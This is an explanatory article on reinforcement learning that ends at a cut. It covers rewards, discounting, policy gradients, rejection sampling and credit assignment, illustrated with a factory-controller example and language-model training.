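# Reinforcement Learning: Learning by Acting Toward a Goal and Being Scored on Progress

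## What does it mean to learn by acting toward a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number rating how well it did, and training then makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to play board games and control robots, and now use it to train the large language models behind chatbots. The name also covers the problem these methods are meant to solve. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore prefer this second sense in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey for computer scientists, where they treat the subject as a class of problems rather than a set of techniques.

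Labelbox's *Reinforcement learning*, a short glossary entry from a data-labelling company, offers two examples of a goal: "earn a high video game score" and "manage a factory efficiently." The two are very different to work with because a video game already has a score, so its makers have decided what counts as playing well. In the example on Educative's *reinforcement learning* course page, a player pilots a spaceship against alien vessels. The pixels on the screen describe the situation, the possible actions include moving right and firing, and the reward is the game's score.

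Unlike a video game, a factory has no built-in score. Running it "efficiently" could mean shipping the most units, wasting the least steel or paying the least overtime. Someone has to choose a number to score it by before training can start. That choice is hard enough to need separate treatment, so the discussion here assumes it has been made.

### The cycle of action and reward

For example, a factory might have one machine and an automatic controller. Every hour, the controller reads how many orders are waiting and how worn the machine is, then either runs the machine or stops it for servicing. At the end of the hour, it receives new readings and a number, here the count of orders shipped that hour, and chooses again.

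The controller is the **agent**. Everything that responds to its choices (the machine, the stock, the customers) is the **environment**, and the number is the **reward**. Barto's introductory article, *Reinforcement Learning*, divides their interaction into discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and takes an action. One step later it receives a reward, a real number, and faces a new state. Both depend on the action and the state in which the agent took it, and they can also depend on chance. Kaelbling and colleagues present the same cycle as an imaginary dialogue between agent and environment, in which the same action, taken twice from the same state, leads to different rewards and different new states.

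An agent's readings may leave out information about its surroundings. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. The same view of a door could come from many locations, each calling for a different move. For convenience, however, much of the theory assumes that the current state contains all the information about what will happen next, so knowing the earlier history would add nothing. A problem that has this property is called a Markov decision process (MDP).

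The agent's rule for choosing actions is its **policy**. For every state, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. The factory controller's policy might be to service a badly worn machine nine times in ten and run it the tenth time. A table can hold these probabilities when the problem is small, but a neural network computes them when it is large. Learning means changing the policy. Chance helps with this, because a controller that always services a worn machine never learns what happens if it runs the machine instead. Trying different actions is called exploration, and Barto notes that it often comes from randomness but doesn't have to.

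An **episode** is one complete attempt at a task. A game ends when the player wins or loses, and a chatbot conversation ends after a number of turns that isn't known in advance. A factory keeps running, so its designers must either divide time into episodes, such as shifts, or find a way to add up rewards that never stop.

### Adding up the rewards

What the agent should maximise is the **return**, the sum of the rewards in an episode, often with later rewards counted for less:

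G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) ranges from 0, where only the next reward counts, to 1, where all rewards count equally.

Suppose the factory's machine is worn and three hours of the shift remain. If the controller services the machine now, the factory ships nothing in the first hour and three orders in each of the next two. If the controller keeps it running, the factory ships two orders an hour until the machine breaks down at the start of the third hour.

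| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Return at γ = 1 | Return at γ = 0.9 | Return at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service first | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 5.13 | 2.25 |
| Keep running | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3.80 | 3.00 |

At γ = 0.9, servicing first gives 0 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.13, and running on gives 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 3.8. At γ = 0.5, running on scores higher, and the two are equal at γ = 2/3. The factory is the same in both columns, so the discount factor is part of the statement of the goal, and whoever picks it decides how much the third hour matters.

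Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a slightly larger example. From one starting state, three choices lead to rewards of 2, 10 and 11, and the larger rewards take longer to reach. The first choice is best if rewards are added up over a fixed number of steps, the second if later rewards are discounted, and the third if rewards are averaged over the long run. With a longer fixed period and a different discount factor, the best choice changes under the first two measures.

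Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. When an interaction has no end, the plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, but the discounted sum stays finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Murphy adds that discounting favors reaching a reward sooner. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction will end at the next step, so rewards far in the future count for less because they may never come. When episodes are short and certain to end, there is little need for discounting, and γ can be 1.

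When outcomes depend on chance, a single episode can mislead. Suppose the worn machine breaks down in the third hour only half the time, and otherwise ships two orders as before. At γ = 0.9, running on now returns 5.42 if the machine holds and 3.8 if it fails. The 5.42 is higher than the 5.13 from servicing, but the average over both outcomes is 4.61, so servicing is still the better plan. (Running on becomes better if the chance of a breakdown falls below about 18%.) Reinforcement learning therefore aims to find a policy π that maximises the *expected* return, E[G], which is the average over all possible outcomes, including any randomness in the policy's own choices.

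That is the objective in theory. Barto remarks that in practice, continued improvement usually matters more than ever reaching the best possible policy. For a sizable problem, that policy may be unknown.

### Looking for a phone signal

A learning agent isn't given the consequences of each plan in advance, as we were in the factory example. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, illustrate its situation with someone using a mobile phone in an unfamiliar place with poor coverage. The person walks around, watching the signal indicator or repeating "Do you hear me now?", until they find a good enough spot or give up.

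Each reading measures the signal only at the caller's current spot. It doesn't show where the signal is best or which way to walk next, so the caller has to try other spots, some of which will be worse. Three bars might be the best reading on the street or the worst, and the caller can't tell which from that reading alone.

In Barto and Dietterich's notation, every location x has a reward R(x), the signal strength there, and the task is to find the location x* where R is largest. The learner does not know R and has no example locations labeled with the right answer. It can only choose an x and observe R(x), which may fluctuate from moment to moment.

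So far this is only a search. It becomes learning when the caller remembers which spot worked and goes straight back to it the next time they need to phone from the same area. Over months they collect good spots in the places they visit often, and they search less or not at all. Barto and Dietterich regard this combination of search and long-term memory as the core of reinforcement learning, which the field's many elaborations can make hard to see. In the factory, the policy serves as the memory, storing what the controller found out about worn machines as a changed probability of servicing them.

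One way the phone case is simpler than the factory is that a signal reading arrives at once and concerns the spot where the caller is standing. The benefit of servicing a machine shows up hours later, mixed with the effects of every other choice made since, so the learner must also work out which action produced it.

### Where the idea and the name come from

The idea is much older than computers. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, stated it as the "Law of Effect." When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. Thorndike also saw that timing matters. He considered four boxes in which a cat could open the door by turning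 a button, but the door would move only after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. He wrote that the cat would learn fastest in the first box and almost certainly never in the last.

Psychologists came to use "reinforcement" for an event that, in the proper relation to a response, makes that response more likely in the same situation. They call this kind of learning instrumental or operant conditioning. Artificial intelligence researchers used the principle almost from the field's beginning. Barto and Dietterich cite work by Alan Turing in 1950, Marvin Minsky in 1954 and 1961, and Arthur Samuel in 1959, and they think the phrase "reinforcement learning" originated in such early studies of artificial learning systems.

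The resemblance between reinforcement learning and animal learning should not be overstated. Barto and Dietterich say that people who build learning machines care more about what is computationally possible than about copying animals. Animal learning is also much messier than the scheme of states, actions and rewards. A reward in that scheme is a number used in a calculation, and its definition doesn't require that anything feel satisfied.

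### A language model as the agent

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

Developers usually train such a model in stages. In **pretraining**, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text. The resulting model, often called a base model, can continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no special tendency to answer questions helpfully.

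**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on a smaller set of prompts and example answers written by people or other models. The model learns to reproduce those answers token by token, and so picks up their style and format.

Reinforcement learning typically follows supervised fine-tuning, but the order is not fixed. Murphy describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied it directly to a pretrained base model, using math and coding problems with known answers. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025), did very well on math and coding tests but less well on more general reasoning. DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning to train the final system, DeepSeek-R1.

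The fit between text generation and the agent's cycle is surprisingly direct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes through it piece by piece:

- The state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far.
- An action is the choice of the next token, from a vocabulary of roughly 32,000 to 128,000.
- The environment does nothing except append that token to the text, so the next state follows with certainty.
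- The policy is the model's own next-token probabilities.

The language model itself serves as the policy, so no one needs to build a separate one. Training adjusts the model's existing weights so that token sequences that earned a higher reward become more probable.

In the standard setup, the model receives a reward only at the end of its response. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the reward as zero for every token except the special one that marks the end, which receives the score for the whole answer. That score may come from a program that compares the answer with a known solution, or from a second model trained on people's preferences between answers.

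Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the model writes sixty tokens, including its working, its answer and the end marker. If the answer is 408, the first fifty-nine tokens each receive a reward of 0 and the last receives 1. Responses are finite, so the discount factor γ is normally 1 and the return is also 1. If the model gives any other answer, the return is 0. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of getting the answer right. A model that solves the problem in 30% of attempts has an expected return of 0.3, and maximising expected return means raising that percentage.

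Discounting would change what the training favours here too. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer would count for about 0.61 after 500 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000, so the training would favour shorter answers.

Actions can also be defined as units larger than a token. Murphy also describes the whole response as one action, taken in a single state (the prompt), after which the episode ends. A language model answering a maths question is then rather like the caller with the phone, who picks a spot and gets a reading. Larger units also suit models that work through a task over many steps. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), an action can be a full reply, a code edit or a call to an outside tool, and the state is the history of the interaction so far. The environment then does more than append a token. After a code edit, for example, a test suite may pass or fail, and the agent has to choose its next action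 based on the result.

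## How does a score differ from a correct answer as a training signal?

When a model's code edit fails its tests, the model receives a low score but isn't shown an edit that would have passed. In supervised learning, it would be shown one, because each training example pairs an input with the correct output. In Barto and Dietterich's example of character recognition, the input is a small image and the correct output is the character it shows, out of 95 printable characters.

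A label is **instructive feedback**, which stays the same whatever the learner did. If the image shows a B, the label is "B" whether the program guessed "8", "R" or "B". A score is **evaluative feedback** because it rates only what the learner did. A program that guesses "8" and scores 0 can rule out "8", but 94 other characters remain possible.

A label contains more information than a score, but someone has to be able to write it. People read handwriting easily, even though they can't explain how, so they can label as many examples as a learner needs. Barto and Dietterich contrast reading handwriting with playing master-level chess or controlling a national power grid. Few people, if any, can do these things well, but they can still judge how well an attempt went. Running a factory efficiently is more like controlling a power grid than reading handwriting.

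### Why the learner has to try the worse action

Finding the better of two actions requires examining both, because "better" is a comparison. Barto and Dietterich call it "logically necessary to examine the inferior alternative." Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory, by contrast, can stop once they find the name, because the other entries don't affect whether it is the right one.

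Suppose the factory's machine ships three orders an hour at low speed and averages four at high speed. In the one hour the controller tries high speed, a jam limits output to two. If the controller always picks the speed with the best record so far, it will stay at low speed and never collect the readings that would correct its estimate for high speed. A supervised learner doesn't get stuck this way, because it keeps receiving examples whatever it predicts.

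Choosing the action with the best record is called **exploitation**, and it competes with exploration for time. The factory loses some orders every hour it tests a speed that turns out worse. Control engineers call this conflict the dual control problem. Supervised learners face it only when they can choose which examples to learn from, a setting called active learning.

A language model explores through the random choice of each token, but exploration doesn't have to be random. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, mentions that for some problems it works to always take the action that looks best, but start with estimates that are too high. If the controller started with an estimate of ten orders an hour for either speed, and averaged each new reading into that estimate, it would be back at high speed by the fourth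 hour despite the jam.

### Data that depend on the learner

A supervised learner does not control which inputs it receives. In Barto and Dietterich's account, they come from a fixed probability distribution, and a mistake on a common input matters more than one on a rare input. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions determine what it sees next. Training data that the current policy produces are called **on-policy data**, and they change whenever the policy does.

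One benefit of on-policy data is that the learner practises mostly in the situations it actually gets into, rather than in the large parts of a complicated environment that may never come up. Barto and Dietterich's example of learning to steer a car down a highway shows most clearly what happens without such data.

An expert drives while a computer records the car's position on the road and the expert's steering at each moment. A supervised learner then fits a function from position to steering, an approach known as behavioral cloning. The recordings include only positions that a good driver visits. Even if the learned function is right for 99.99% of them, at ten steering decisions a second it makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. One mistake might happen when the right wheels are on the edge of the highway and put them off the road. The expert never drove there, so no example covers what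 to do next, and the car could easily crash.

Barto and Dietterich conclude that supervised learning can't solve such a problem even with a perfect teacher. That is a little strong, since they also describe a partial remedy. ALVINN, a steering project from around 1991, added synthetic examples in which the car was far off the road, with the right steering for each. This works when the designers can anticipate where the learner will go wrong and know how to recover from there.

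A reinforcement learner gets this experience by making the mistakes. A crash brings a large negative reward, so the learner comes to avoid the actions that led to it, and eventually the risky positions near the edge of the lane. Since crashing real cars is expensive, this practice often takes place in simulation. The learner also isn't limited to what a teacher could do. Human experts changed how they played certain backgammon positions after studying the policy that the program TD-Gammon had learned.

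### Two gradients

Neural networks learn in small steps. Each step computes a gradient, which is the direction of change in the network's weights that raises some quantity fastest, and moves the weights a little way along it. Write π(a) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in the current situation, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. The two kinds of training then move the weights along

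- supervised learning: ∇ log π(correct answer)
- reinforcement learning: R · ∇ log π(sampled action)

The supervised rule raises the logarithm of the probability of the labeled answer. The other rule takes an action that the policy happened to choose and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward R. It may look like a rule of thumb, but it follows from the aim of raising expected reward. With a sum over all the available actions, the expected reward is

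E[R] = Σ π(a) R(a)

Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the reward attached to each action, so

∇E[R] = Σ R(a) ∇π(a)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a) / π(a), which means that ∇π(a) can be replaced by π(a) ∇ log π(a):

∇E[R] = Σ π(a) · R(a) ∇ log π(a)

The last line is an average over actions chosen with the policy's probabilities, so the learner can estimate it by choosing one action, observing the reward and computing R · ∇ log π(a). This calculation doesn't require the rewards of the actions it didn't take or any information about how the reward was produced. R can therefore come from a test suite, a customer or a game.

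Williams named this family of algorithms REINFORCE and proved that, with a single learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. Methods that follow this gradient upward are now called **policy gradient** methods. His general version first subtracts a reference value, or baseline, from the reward. This leaves the average update unchanged but matters for assigning credit to single actions.

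For a language model, the action can be a whole response. As Jang (2026) explains in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so one final reward of 0 or 1 multiplies the gradient of every token. Treating each token as a separate action gives the same update, as long as the only reward comes at the end.

### A squealing machine

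Suppose the machine in the factory starts to squeal, and the only correct response is to oil it. The controller keeps running it with probability 0.5, oils it with probability 0.3 and shuts it down with probability 0.2.

The network behind the policy produces one number for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For softmax, the gradient of log π(a) with respect to the logits has a simple form: 1 for the action a and 0 for the others, minus the current probabilities. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, describe it as the difference between a target distribution and the model's prediction. If an engineer has labeled the squeal "oil", the target is (0, 1, 0) and the supervised update is

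(0, 1, 0) − (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) = (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2)

Without the label, the controller samples an action and receives 1 for oiling and 0 for anything else.

| Sampled action | Probability | Reward | Update to the logits (run, oil, shut down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Oil | 0.3 | 1 | (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2) |
| Shut down | 0.2 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Average | | 0.3 | (−0.15, +0.21, −0.06) |

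The average update points in the same direction as the supervised one but is only 0.3 times as large, because the controller has a 0.3 chance of finding the answer by itself. In seven tries out of ten, nothing changes. If the chance were one in a thousand, the average update would be a thousandth of the supervised one, which is why learning is so difficult when success is rare.

Penalising mistakes speeds this up, but it also makes the lack of a label more obvious. Suppose a wrong action now earns −1. When the controller keeps the machine running, the update is (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2), which makes both oiling and shutting down more likely, although shutting down is also wrong. These errors cancel only on average, giving (−0.30, +0.42, −0.12), which is again the supervised direction. Barto and Dietterich point to the reason, which is that a supervised learner can compute the gradient for each example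 separately, while the gradient in reinforcement learning depends on how the rewards of two or more actions compare.

The two updates diverge when more than one answer is right. Suppose the squeal is harmless, so that running and oiling both earn 1 and shutting down earns 0. The average update is then (+0.10, +0.06, −0.16), which favors both good actions. If an engineer had written "oil" as the label, the update from that label would still be (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2), which strongly discourages running the machine even though running is also correct. Text often allows more than one right answer. Xie and colleagues observe that the next token in a demonstration is rarely the only valid continuation, but standard supervised fine-tuning treats it as if it were.

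### Easy problems and hard problems

A larger step size would cancel the factor of 0.3 if there were a single problem. With many problems, each has its own factor, and the factors change which problems the training concentrates on.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general case. If p is the probability that the model solves a problem, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 follows ∇p, while supervised learning follows ∇ log p, which is ∇p divided by p. Suppose a policy like the controller's solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The supervised updates to the right answer's logit are 0.10 and 0.99, so the hard problem's update is about ten times as large. The average reinforcement updates are 0.09 and 0.0099, so the easy problem's update is about nine times as large.

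The same paper proves that averaging ∇ log π over only the successful attempts gives the supervised gradient, ∇ log p. Suppose the controller meets the squeal ten times and oils the machine in three of them. The gradients from those three successes sum to 3 × (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). Dividing this sum by ten, the number of attempts, gives the reinforcement update, and dividing it by three, the number of successes, gives the supervised one. The controller still has to succeed at least once, so with a limited number of attempts, dividing by successes only approximates ∇ log p even on average, though more attempts bring it closer.

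The paper calls likelihood the principled objective and reinforcement learning a workaround for tasks where the model has to sample an answer before anyone can check it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes a procedure that samples until it has a chosen number of correct answers and then fine-tunes on them, which also optimises the logarithm of the success probability. But it says that when a question has several correct answers, this objective has no natural interpretation as maximum likelihood, and that a rigorous justification for the logarithm may not exist. This doubt seems fair, since a developer who wants to solve as many problems as possible has good reason to maximise the average success probability itself, while one who wants no problem left unsolved has reason to prefer the logarithm.

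### Turning labels into scores

A designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by hiding the label, letting the learner answer and giving a larger reward for a smaller error. Barto and Dietterich add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to do this, because it makes the problem harder.

The conversion can also be done mathematically, without hiding anything. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the gradient of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a policy gradient in which the model samples its own response. The reward is 1 if the response exactly matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and the update is multiplied by 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives that response. In the squealing-machine case, the model samples oiling 30% of the time and its update is 1/0.3 times as large, so the average is again (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). The paper attributes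 much of the trouble fine-tuned models have beyond their training data to the factor 1/π, which becomes huge when the model gives the demonstration a low probability. Experiments must determine whether this holds for trained models.

This rewriting doesn't turn demonstrations into on-policy data. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) points out that the contexts remain "teacher-forced", meaning that the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens instead of its own. Formally, the model may sample the next token, but it never has to continue from a mistake, like the car trained only on good driving.

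Replacing labels with a reward for right answers can also change what the learner ends up with. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model for making decisions, says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability." Suppose identical squeals need oil 60% of the time and a shutdown the other 40%. Supervised training on many labeled cases leads to probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, because those make the labels most likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the best policy is to oil every time, which earns 0.6 on average, while choosing oil 60% of the time and a shutdown 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

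*SanSi* remedies this by subtracting the model's probability for its answer from the reward. A confident wrong answer is then penalized more than a hesitant one, and the model does best by reporting the true frequencies. In three training runs with each method, accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 71.7% with this reward and from 71.3% to 72.6% with an ordinary supervised loss. So learning from a score, though harder, needn't give a worse result, at least on a task with a limited set of options.

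### Turning scores into labels

A reinforcement learning problem can't in general be converted into a supervised one, because nobody has the right answers. One could define the learner's error as its regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it got. But Barto and Dietterich note that measuring regret requires knowing the best action, and anyone who knows the best action doesn't need to measure regret.

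A more promising idea is to treat the rewards as labels. The learner records which actions it tried and what each one earned, fits a function that predicts reward, and then picks the action with the highest predicted reward. This is useful, but choosing the best action isn't quite the same aim as predicting accurately, which is the aim of supervised learning. Suppose three machine speeds truly earn 2, 5 and 4. One predictor gives 2.1, 4.4 and 4.5, and another gives 10, 20 and 15. The first is better by the standard of supervised learning because its errors are much smaller, but it recommends the third speed. The second recommends the best speed, even though its predictions are all far too high.

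When actions have lasting effects, learning from a fixed set of records is also hard because the learner needs to act well in the states that a good policy visits, and it can't know which states those are until it has a good policy.

### Training on one's own successes

Developers often turn scores into labels through rejection sampling, in which the model writes candidate answers and the scores determine which ones to train on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the steps: sample several responses to each prompt, keep the ones that a reward model rates highest, and fine-tune on those with the same loss as for human-written examples. Llama 2 Chat and WebGPT both used rejection sampling. For maths problems, developers can filter responses by checking the final answer.

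We can compare this with the table for the squealing machine. With rewards of 0 and 1, failed attempts contribute nothing to the gradient and each successful one contributes ∇ log π(sampled action). Supervised training on the successful attempts computes the same terms, so its first step is a policy-gradient step, except that it may divide by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts.

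*DeepSeekMath* (2024) shows how supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and several reinforcement learning methods are related by writing them as one formula. The methods differ in where the responses come from, what judges them and how strongly each one counts. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a fixed dataset, the people who selected the dataset have already judged them, and every response counts equally.

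After the first step, though, rejection sampling and on-policy training begin to differ, because the stored successes came from the old policy and the new one would produce different attempts. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) identifies two drawbacks of keeping the old pool. The original model may have failed many of the problems, wasting much of the sampling, while an improved model would succeed more often. The pool is also finite, so the model can overfit to it. Repeating the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning reduces both drawbacks, and with a fresh sample for every step, rejection sampling is equivalent to the policy gradient.

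The equivalence is also looser when failures carry negative rewards. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) argues that fine-tuning on correct answers approximates a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1. It assumes that, where a right and a wrong solution differ, their gradients are equal in size and opposite in direction. This is seldom exactly true for softmax. Even with only two options, the gradients are opposite but equal in size only when each option has probability one half.

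Discarding failures still makes sense when the data are old, because training can keep lowering the logarithm of a stored failure's probability without limit and ruin the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing the failures gives the objective an upper bound and keeps training stable. However, the model then learns nothing from what went wrong.

Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) take the view stated in their title, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. This view fits rejection sampling well, because the fitting step is ordinary supervised learning and the reinforcement learning lies in producing better data for that step.

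### Targets the learner computes for itself

Other methods learn to predict how good a situation is before choosing actions. A **value function** V(s) estimates the return the agent can expect from state s onward. Temporal-difference methods train it on pairs of a state and a target value, which looks like supervised learning. The target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

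Suppose the worn machine again has three hours of the shift left, with γ = 0.9. Servicing it earns 0 this hour and leaves a fresh machine with two hours to go, whose true value is 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7. With that correct value, the target for servicing is 0 + 0.9 × 5.7 = 5.13, as in the original calculation. But if the controller currently estimates the fresh machine's value at only 4, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This is less than the 3.8 from running on, so for now the controller rates the worse plan higher. The target rises as the estimate for the fresh machine improves.

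Barto and Dietterich give two reasons why temporal-difference methods are not true supervised learning. First, the targets come from the learner's own estimates, a practice called bootstrapping, so they change as the learner trains, while a teacher's labels would stay fixed. Second, the states in the training data depend on the current policy and value estimates. Many supervised learning algorithms can still be used to fit the targets.

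Some writers don't separate reinforcement learning from supervised learning. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, uses "reinforcement learning" for any method whose objective reaches the algorithm as numerical rewards, which makes supervised learning a special case. The post notes that this is much broader than what people normally mean. Barto and Dietterich keep the distinction, but they write that researchers don't fully agree on it and that newer formulations and algorithms can "significantly blur some of these distinctions" or make them irrelevant. Rejection sampling, for example, uses a supervised loss, but the learner wrote the training examples and a score determined which ones to keep.

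## How is the contribution of a single action worked out?

A reward often arrives long after the actions that led to it. A factory may make a dozen decisions about an order before learning whether it reached the customer on time, and a language model may write thousands of tokens before a checker evaluates its answer. **Credit assignment** means working out how much each action contributed to the result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, cite Minsky's 1961 work for the term and note that behavioral researchers call the same difficulty the distal reward problem. The most common method, according to *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022), assigns credit by timing alone, so every action before the outcome gets credit for it.

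Suppose the factory gets a reward of 1 if an order arrives on time and 0 if it is late. With γ = 1, the expected return at any point is the chance of on-time delivery, which starts at 0.4. The controller puts the order on the fast machine, and the chance rises to 0.6. It then lets another customer's job go first, and the chance drops to 0.3. Finally, it sends the order by courier, and the order arrives on time.

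### From the return to the advantage

The crudest rule credits every action with the whole return G, so the weights move along

G · [∇ log π(a₁) + ∇ log π(a₂) + ∇ log π(a₃)]

where each π(a) is the probability of that action in the situation where the controller took it. All three decisions get a credit of 1.

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so a better rule counts only later rewards. In the earlier example of a worn machine that kept running, the factory shipped two orders in the first hour, two in the second and none in the third. If we use the whole return, each hour's decision is credited with 4. If we count only the rewards that followed each decision, the credits are 4, 2 and 0. This removes some noise and leaves the average update unchanged. The two rules give the same result in the late-or-on-time example, where the only reward comes at the end.

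With rewards of 0 and 1, no action ever gets negative credit. Subtracting a **baseline** b, a reference value for what usually happens, fixes this. The baseline can be any number that doesn't depend on the action, because its average effect is zero:

Σ π(a) · b · ∇ log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Since the controller delivers 40% of such orders on time, 0.4 is a natural baseline. Every decision behind an on-time order then gets 1 − 0.4 = +0.6, and every decision behind a late one gets −0.4.

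To tell the decisions within one order apart, the learner can use the value function V(s) to estimate the return from each situation along the way. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy afterward. The **advantage** is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Schulman and colleagues explain that using the advantage as the credit gives almost the lowest possible variance. This credit raises an action's probability only when the action is better than the policy's average in that situation.

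The learner doesn't usually know Q. In its place it can use the temporal-difference target r + γV(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next situation. This gives the **temporal-difference error**:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the change in value across one action, plus any reward received during it. No further reward is available once the order has arrived, so the value is then 0 and the courier's error is 1 + 0 − 0.3 = +0.7.

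| Decision | Chance before | Chance after | Temporal-difference error | Whole-episode credit, baseline 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the fast machine | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Let another job go first | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| Send by courier | 0.3 | 1 (arrived) | +0.7 | +0.6 |

The stepwise credits add up to +0.6 because the values in between cancel. They split this total among the decisions, whereas whole-episode credit gives the full +0.6 to each one. Whole-episode credit therefore makes the controller more likely to let the other job go first again, even though doing so halved the order's chances.

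Some of the courier's +0.7 is luck. If couriers are on time nine times in ten, the courier's advantage is 0.9 − 0.3 = +0.6, and the other 0.1 comes from this one having been on time. When a courier is late, the error is −0.3. The average error over both cases is 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the advantage. Schulman and colleagues prove that the temporal-difference error always equals the advantage on average if the value function is correct.

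### Why averaging works, and what it costs

Whole-episode credit is inaccurate for decisions in single episodes, but it is right on average. Suppose the controller lets the other job go first half the time, and holding its place would have given the order a 0.9 chance. The average of 0.3 and 0.9 is the 0.6 in the table. As with the squealing machine, the softmax gradient for the logit of "let the other job go first" is 1 − 0.5 when the controller chooses that action and −0.5 when it doesn't. Multiplying this gradient by the credit gives the logit's update.

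| What happened | Share of orders | Update with whole-episode credit | Update with stepwise credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other job first, on time | 15% | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Other job first, late | 35% | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Held its place, on time | 45% | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Held its place, late | 5% | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Average | | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The average update is the same with both kinds of credit, so the controller learns to hold its place with either, given enough orders. But with whole-episode credit, one order in five moves the policy in the wrong direction. The updates have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the controller would need roughly 210 orders to bring the error in the average down to a tenth of the average itself. With stepwise credit, one order is enough if the values are exact.

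Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance of the estimate grows with the length of the task, because the effect of each action gets mixed up with the effects of all the others.

### When the value estimates are wrong

In practice a second neural network, often called a critic, learns V from experience. Suppose it wrongly puts the order's chance at 0.95 after the other job has gone first. Letting that job go first then gets 0.95 − 0.6 = +0.35, while holding the order's place gets 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.30. Training favors the worse decision on average, and more orders help only if they correct the critic. Schulman and colleagues consider this kind of bias more harmful than variance, because it may leave the algorithm at a poor solution even with unlimited data.

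Their remedy, generalized advantage estimation, adds later temporal-difference errors to the current one with shrinking weights:

Â = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0 only the action's own error counts, and at λ = 1 the sum equals the actual later rewards minus V(s).

| Decision | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the fast machine | +0.2 | +0.225 | +0.6 |
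| Let another job go first | −0.3 | +0.05 | +0.4 |
| Send by courier | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Raising λ gives real outcomes more weight, which reduces the effect of the critic's mistakes. If the critic is right, later errors average zero, so raising λ only adds noise. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) presents λ as a trade-off between sensitivity to critic error and variance from sampled rewards.

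The discount factor can also reduce variance, even when the task has no discounting. Schulman and colleagues show that discounting roughly amounts to ignoring effects that arrive more than 1/(1 − γ) steps later. With γ = 0.99 and hourly decisions, the controller would get almost no credit for maintenance whose benefits appear after a month. In their experiments on simulated walking robots, the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because λ introduces far less bias when the critic is reasonably accurate.

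### Comparing attempts at the same task

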